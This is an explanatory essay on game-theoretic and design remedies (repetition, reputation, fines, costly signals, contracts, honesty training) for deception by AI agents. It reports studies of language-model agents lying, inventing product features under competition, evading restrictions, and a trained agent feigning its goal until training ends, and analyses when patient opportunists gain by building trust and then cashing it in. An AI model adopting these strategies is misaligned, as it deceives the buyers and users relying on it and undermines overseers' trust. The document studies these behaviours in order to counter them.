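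Press coverage can make such evidence seem more plentiful than it is. AsiaOne's *China's AI agents can lie and scheme* (2026) carries a Reuters review of more than 200 documents on agents that run on Chinese models. Reuters found at least 20 studies or evaluations since 2025 that describe deception, self-replication or attempts to get around restrictions. One of these, from March, appears to be the Bidding Arena, so it doesn't count as a separate finding. Most of the other cases also come from controlled experiments, many designed to provoke failures, so the total is weak evidence of how often agents deceive people in ordinary use.

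## What makes honesty the better strategy

In most of the experiments on language-model agents, a lie had no consequences for the liar once the game or sale was over. Agents with many different goals may then have a reason to lie. If lying has bad consequences for them later, fewer will have one, and measuring how many fewer would test the claim that deception serves a wide range of goals.

### When the other side remembers

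Suppose a lie gains the bidding agent g once, and the buyer then refuses to deal with it again. Honest trade with this buyer was worth v per round, so the agent forfeits v in every later round. Let d be the weight it gives to the next round compared with this one, which may reflect impatience or the chance that there will be a next round at all. The total loss is

dv + d²v + d³v + … = dv / (1 − d),

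so the lie doesn't pay if

g ≤ dv / (1 − d).

If g is 4 and v is 1, d must be at least 0.8 for honesty to do as well as deception. With an 80 per cent chance of a further order after each one, the agent can expect four more orders, and losing them cancels the gain from deceiving.

The risk of losing drivers' trust removes the reason to lie for some goals but not others. A navigation assistant whose goal is to sell fuel at the motorway services needs drivers to believe it when the motorway is clear, so it loses sales if they stop trusting it. An assistant whose goal is to play as many adverts as possible always benefits from sending drivers down the slower road. Since honest reports never help it do that, it loses nothing when drivers stop listening and has no reason to be honest, however much it values future rewards.

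The condition is also harder to meet when lies often go unnoticed. If the buyer discovers only a share q of lies, the expected loss is multiplied by q. In the example, d must be at least 0.89 if the buyer discovers half of all lies, and about 0.98 if the buyer discovers one in ten.

Buyers can't punish a seller they can't identify, and a seller that can change its name loses only what the new name costs. *Reputation Effects with Endogenous Records* (2023) analyses a patient player that can easily erase its past actions. Even if some players are honest and never erase anything, an opportunistic player earns little more in the long run than the minimum that others can hold it to. Easy erasure therefore hurts the player that uses it, because others have little reason to trust a clean record.

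A known last round can remove the reason to be honest in earlier rounds too. In the last of ten rounds, the seller has nothing to lose by lying. The buyer expects this and won't trust the seller in that round, however the seller behaved before. The seller therefore has nothing to lose by lying in the ninth round either, and the same reasoning applies back to the first. Yet people seem to build reputations early on. Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, showed that a little uncertainty about a player's payoffs is enough to explain this. If buyers think there is even a small chance that a seller dislikes lying, the seller has a reason to protect that belief until near the end.

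Refusing to listen to a liar can also hurt the listener, who may prefer to forgive. Kivinen and Kuzmics (2025), in *Renegotiation-Proof Cheap Talk*, study an adviser and a decision-maker who face a new problem each round. The decision-maker can get its best possible outcome in equilibrium, but no outcome close to that survives if the two can renegotiate. They can usually sustain a compromise instead, such as one where the adviser tells the truth and the decision-maker doesn't use that information entirely to its own advantage.

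### Trust built to be spent

Someone who is honest for the sake of future business may stop when a big enough opportunity arrives. *A Theory of Credibility* (Sobel, 1985) considers a person who must decide whether to trust someone whose motives are uncertain. The second person can demonstrate reliability only through conduct, and so benefits from supplying accurate and valuable information for a while. The theory also describes when it is advantageous to "cash in" on the resulting reputation.

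Suppose half of all sellers are reliable and half are waiting for an order large enough to be worth cheating on. If both kinds deliver four small orders on time, the buyer should still be only 50 per cent confident before placing a large one. If the opportunists cheated on one small order in five, four good deliveries would raise the buyer's confidence to about 71 per cent. A delivery record is therefore least useful for detecting the most patient opportunists. MI5 had Pujol send the Germans largely accurate reports for similar reasons, and the robot that pretends that its goal is corner A until training ends uses the same strategy.

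An agent may also act more honestly than its own reluctance to lie would make it. Pei (2023) finds that a sender prefers to imitate people who are more reluctant to lie, because others trust those people more. A buyer who sees a seller act only honestly may therefore learn little about how much the seller minds lying.

One precaution is to keep early stakes small. *Starting small to communicate* (Atakan, Koçkesen and Kubilay, 2020) models an adviser whose goals are known to everyone and a decision-maker who may have a hidden bias and misuse the advice. If the potential bias is large and initial trust is low, the best arrangement starts with minor decisions and moves on to more important ones. A biased decision-maker then has a reason to behave well early to get good advice later. Similarly, a buyer could give a supplier trial orders that gradually get bigger. But the largest order would come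 last, when the supplier has no future business to protect, so this may only delay the betrayal.

### Fines for bluffing

A penalty can work even if the two sides never meet again. In the war game, a weak army earns 2 if it bluffs and the target spares it, and 1 if it retreats and the target attacks. Suppose an inspector discovers a bluff with probability q and fines the bluffer c. Bluffing then earns 2 − qc on average, so it stops paying when

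qc > 1.

If the inspector discovers a quarter of all bluffs, the fine must exceed 4 to deter bluffing. With Ward and colleagues' payoffs, no army can earn more than 3 in a game, so a bluffer that is caught would owe more than it could have won. An agent with a small budget couldn't pay such a fine, which limits the fine's deterrent effect.

Smaller fines may not reduce bluffing at all. When 90 per cent of armies are strong, every weak army carries on bluffing until qc passes 1. When only 20 per cent are strong, weak armies bluff a quarter of the time, because that rate leaves the target indifferent between attacking and sparing. A small fine doesn't alter the target's payoffs, so the rate stays the same, but the target attacks less. If the target attacks a share *a* of defenders, weak armies are indifferent when

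2(1 − *a*) − qc = 1.

When qc is 0.5, *a* falls from 0.5 to 0.25. Strong armies benefit because the target trusts them more often, but an observer who counted only bluffs would conclude that the fine had failed.

### Costly signals and checkable claims

An honest agent can also set itself apart by doing something that a liar would find not worth doing. In the economist Michael Spence's model of the job market, employers can't observe ability, but able workers find education easier, so a degree can reveal ability even if the worker learned nothing useful. Similarly, suppose a certificate of punctuality brings a factory extra business worth 3. If the certificate costs a punctual factory 1 and an unpunctual one 5, only the punctual factory will get it.

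In 1975 the biologist Amotz Zahavi proposed the handicap principle, which holds that animal signals such as the peacock's plumage are honest because they are costly. Many biologists accepted it after Alan Grafen published a supporting model in 1990. Penn and Számadó (2019), in *The Handicap Principle*, argue that Grafen's model supports a different idea, that signals stay honest because strengthening them costs low-quality males more than high-quality ones. Számadó, Zachar and colleagues (2023), in *Honesty in signalling games is maintained by trade-offs rather than costs*, show that the cost of an honest signal at equilibrium has no effect on whether honesty is stable. An honest signal can cost nothing, or even benefit the signaller, provided that exaggerating would leave the signaller worse off than being honest.

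A guarantee that pays buyers more than 0.6 contracts' worth for each late delivery makes honesty the better strategy, because a factory that falsely promises delivery in three weeks loses more than it gains, while the guarantee costs a punctual factory nothing.

Buyers don't need guarantees for claims they can check. Suppose five factories need one, two, three, four and five weeks, and each can prove its time by showing an order book that it can't forge. The one-week factory shows its book. Buyers then know that a factory that doesn't show its book needs 3.5 weeks on average, so the two-week factory gains by showing its book too. The same reasoning applies to the three-week factory and then the four-week one. Only the five-week factory has no reason to show its book, and buyers can infer from this that it is the slowest.

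Buyers learn less from a factory's silence if some factories have no order book or find it expensive to share. A slow factory can then pass for a fast one that had an innocent reason to say nothing. Buyers may also fail to draw the right conclusion from silence if they reason only a step or two ahead.

### Reputation, mediators and contracts

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested several remedies on six models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The models played four games in which self-interest leads to a worse result for everyone, and were told to maximise their own points. This table shows average payoffs on a scale where 0 per cent is what players get if everyone acts selfishly and 100 per cent is what they get if everyone cooperates.

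| Arrangement | What it adds to the game | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | 7% |
| Repetition | The same players meet again, with an 80% chance of a further round each time | 59% |
| Reputation | Partners change every round, but players see a partner's recent history | 32% |
| Extended reputation | Players also see the histories of the partner's earlier partners | 23% |
| Mediation | Players can let a mediator choose for them, by a rule that everyone knows | 70% |
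| Contracts | Players can agree to payments that depend on what each of them does | 80% |

In one version of the prisoner's dilemma, both players earn 2 if they cooperate, but a player who defects against a cooperator earns 3. If both sign a contract requiring a defector to pay the other player 2, defecting against a cooperator earns only 1, so cooperating is better.

Tewolde and colleagues prove that rational players could sustain cooperation under all of these arrangements, so the large differences come from how the models play. Reputation worked especially badly. Models usually defected against partners who had just defected, but they also cooperated less with partners who had just cooperated than with those who had no history.

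Shi and colleagues point out that the study tests whether cooperation holds, not whether agents keep their stated commitments, so it doesn't measure truthfulness. In their own experiment, whether a model became more honest over ten rounds depended on the game. Contracts and mediators may make honesty matter less, because players no longer have to take each other's word. These contracts also cover only what a player will do, so they don't address the bidding agent's lies about its factory's capabilities.

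Bhandary and colleagues gave some of their GPT-5-mini agents a record of how often each neighbour's declarations had matched its actions. The share of runs in which the shared resources ran out fell from 13 per cent to zero, although the agents fought about as much as before. These group outcomes don't establish that agents lied less because they had a reputation to protect. Lying did become less common in a separate test where the researchers told agents how much of the shared resource was left.

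### Sellers that invent features

In *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured truthfulness directly. They had language models write listings for products from real brand catalogues, showing each model its rivals' listings but only some of its own product's true features. They then measured what share of the features each model added were invented. Under pressure to compete, this share was between 63 and 80 per cent, even when the models were instructed to be honest.

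The simulated marketplace couldn't check any of these claims. It saw only customer complaints, including some from satisfied buyers who complained by mistake. It lowered a seller's rating by

*k*(1 + λ*r*) × max(0, D − τ),

where D is the complaint rate, *r* is the current rating from 0 to 1, and *k* sets the overall severity. The allowance τ, about 7.5 per cent, covers mistaken complaints, so a seller with a complaint rate of 5 per cent loses nothing. The term with λ makes complaints count up to 4.6 times as much against highly rated sellers, because the researchers assume that buyers scrutinise trusted sellers less. Honest sellers kept all their sales under this rule, compared with 91 per cent under a strong flat penalty on every complaint.

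The penalty alone barely changed the sellers' behaviour. They invented fewer features only when they also received a short note after each fall in their rating. The note reminded them to watch their reputation and sales and to reconsider what might have reduced them. When the sellers kept this lesson in memory, the share of invented features settled at 20 per cent for Llama 3.3 70B and 16 per cent for Gemma 3 27B. Without memory, they went back to inventing features once their ratings recovered. Explaining the penalty in the prompt every round left the share near 50 per cent.

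Yang and colleagues conclude that the sellers became honest out of self-interest rather than obedience. They point out that sellers who faced no penalty kept lying, and that a generic note sent at the same times had no effect. But the sellers who faced no penalty never received the specific note, so this comparison can't separate the note's effect from the penalty's. The researchers also report that a version of the note shown every round made sellers honest whether or not they faced a penalty for lying. The sellers may therefore have treated the note as a hint about what they were supposed to do.

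The experiment also didn't change the models' weights. Reinforcement learning wouldn't need a note, because lower reward changes the weights directly, but the training would have to connect the lost sales to the lie that caused them.

A seller that never reforms still loses sales as its rating falls. A perfectly calculating seller could lie just enough to stay within the allowance. The researchers estimate that this would cause a harm rate of about 2 per cent, or 9 per cent if only three in ten misled buyers complained. The rule fails when lies lead to hardly more complaints than honest sales do.

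### Changing the payoffs or the agent

Penalties and reputations can deter an agent no matter who trained it, but only if it cares about what it could lose. They also fail when lies stay hidden or the agent can start again under a new name. Training an agent to be honest whatever the payoff could cover these cases. In the customer-service experiment, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 almost never lied, although they gained nothing by being honest. But honesty fine-tuning worked only partly on Llama 3.1 8B, and neither result guarantees honesty in unfamiliar situations.

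Ward and colleagues propose a different kind of training, based on path-specific objectives, that stops rewarding an agent for effects it achieves through another agent's decision. The training run where the weak army learned to retreat worked in much the same way.

Honest agents can also do well commercially. *A Reputation for Honesty* (Fudenberg, Gao and Pei, 2020) compares a firm that always does what it announces with an opportunist that has the same payoffs but can break its word. Suppose good service earns a trusted firm 1 when its costs are low, which is three quarters of the time, and loses it 1 when they are high. A firm that keeps a reputation for always giving good service averages 0.5. A firm with a reputation for honesty can announce poor service when costs are high and give up the sale, which raises its average to 0.75.

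This advantage can disappear if customers suspect that only an opportunist would promise good service. An honest firm then avoids the promise and earns nothing. The suspicion can't last if circumstances sometimes leave a firm able to offer only one kind of service, because honest firms then have to announce each kind occasionally. But a patient opportunist can earn the same high return by imitating the honest firm, so customers' trust also benefits agents that would lie when lying is profitable.

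Companies that choose agents by their profits may also drop the honest ones wherever lying is more profitable. Tewolde and colleagues found a similar effect on cooperation when they simulated users switching to more successful models. With none of the arrangements, the more cooperative GPT-4o disappeared and average payoffs fell to 2 per cent of the cooperative level. Payoffs rose to at least 99 per cent of that level with repetition, mediation or contracts.
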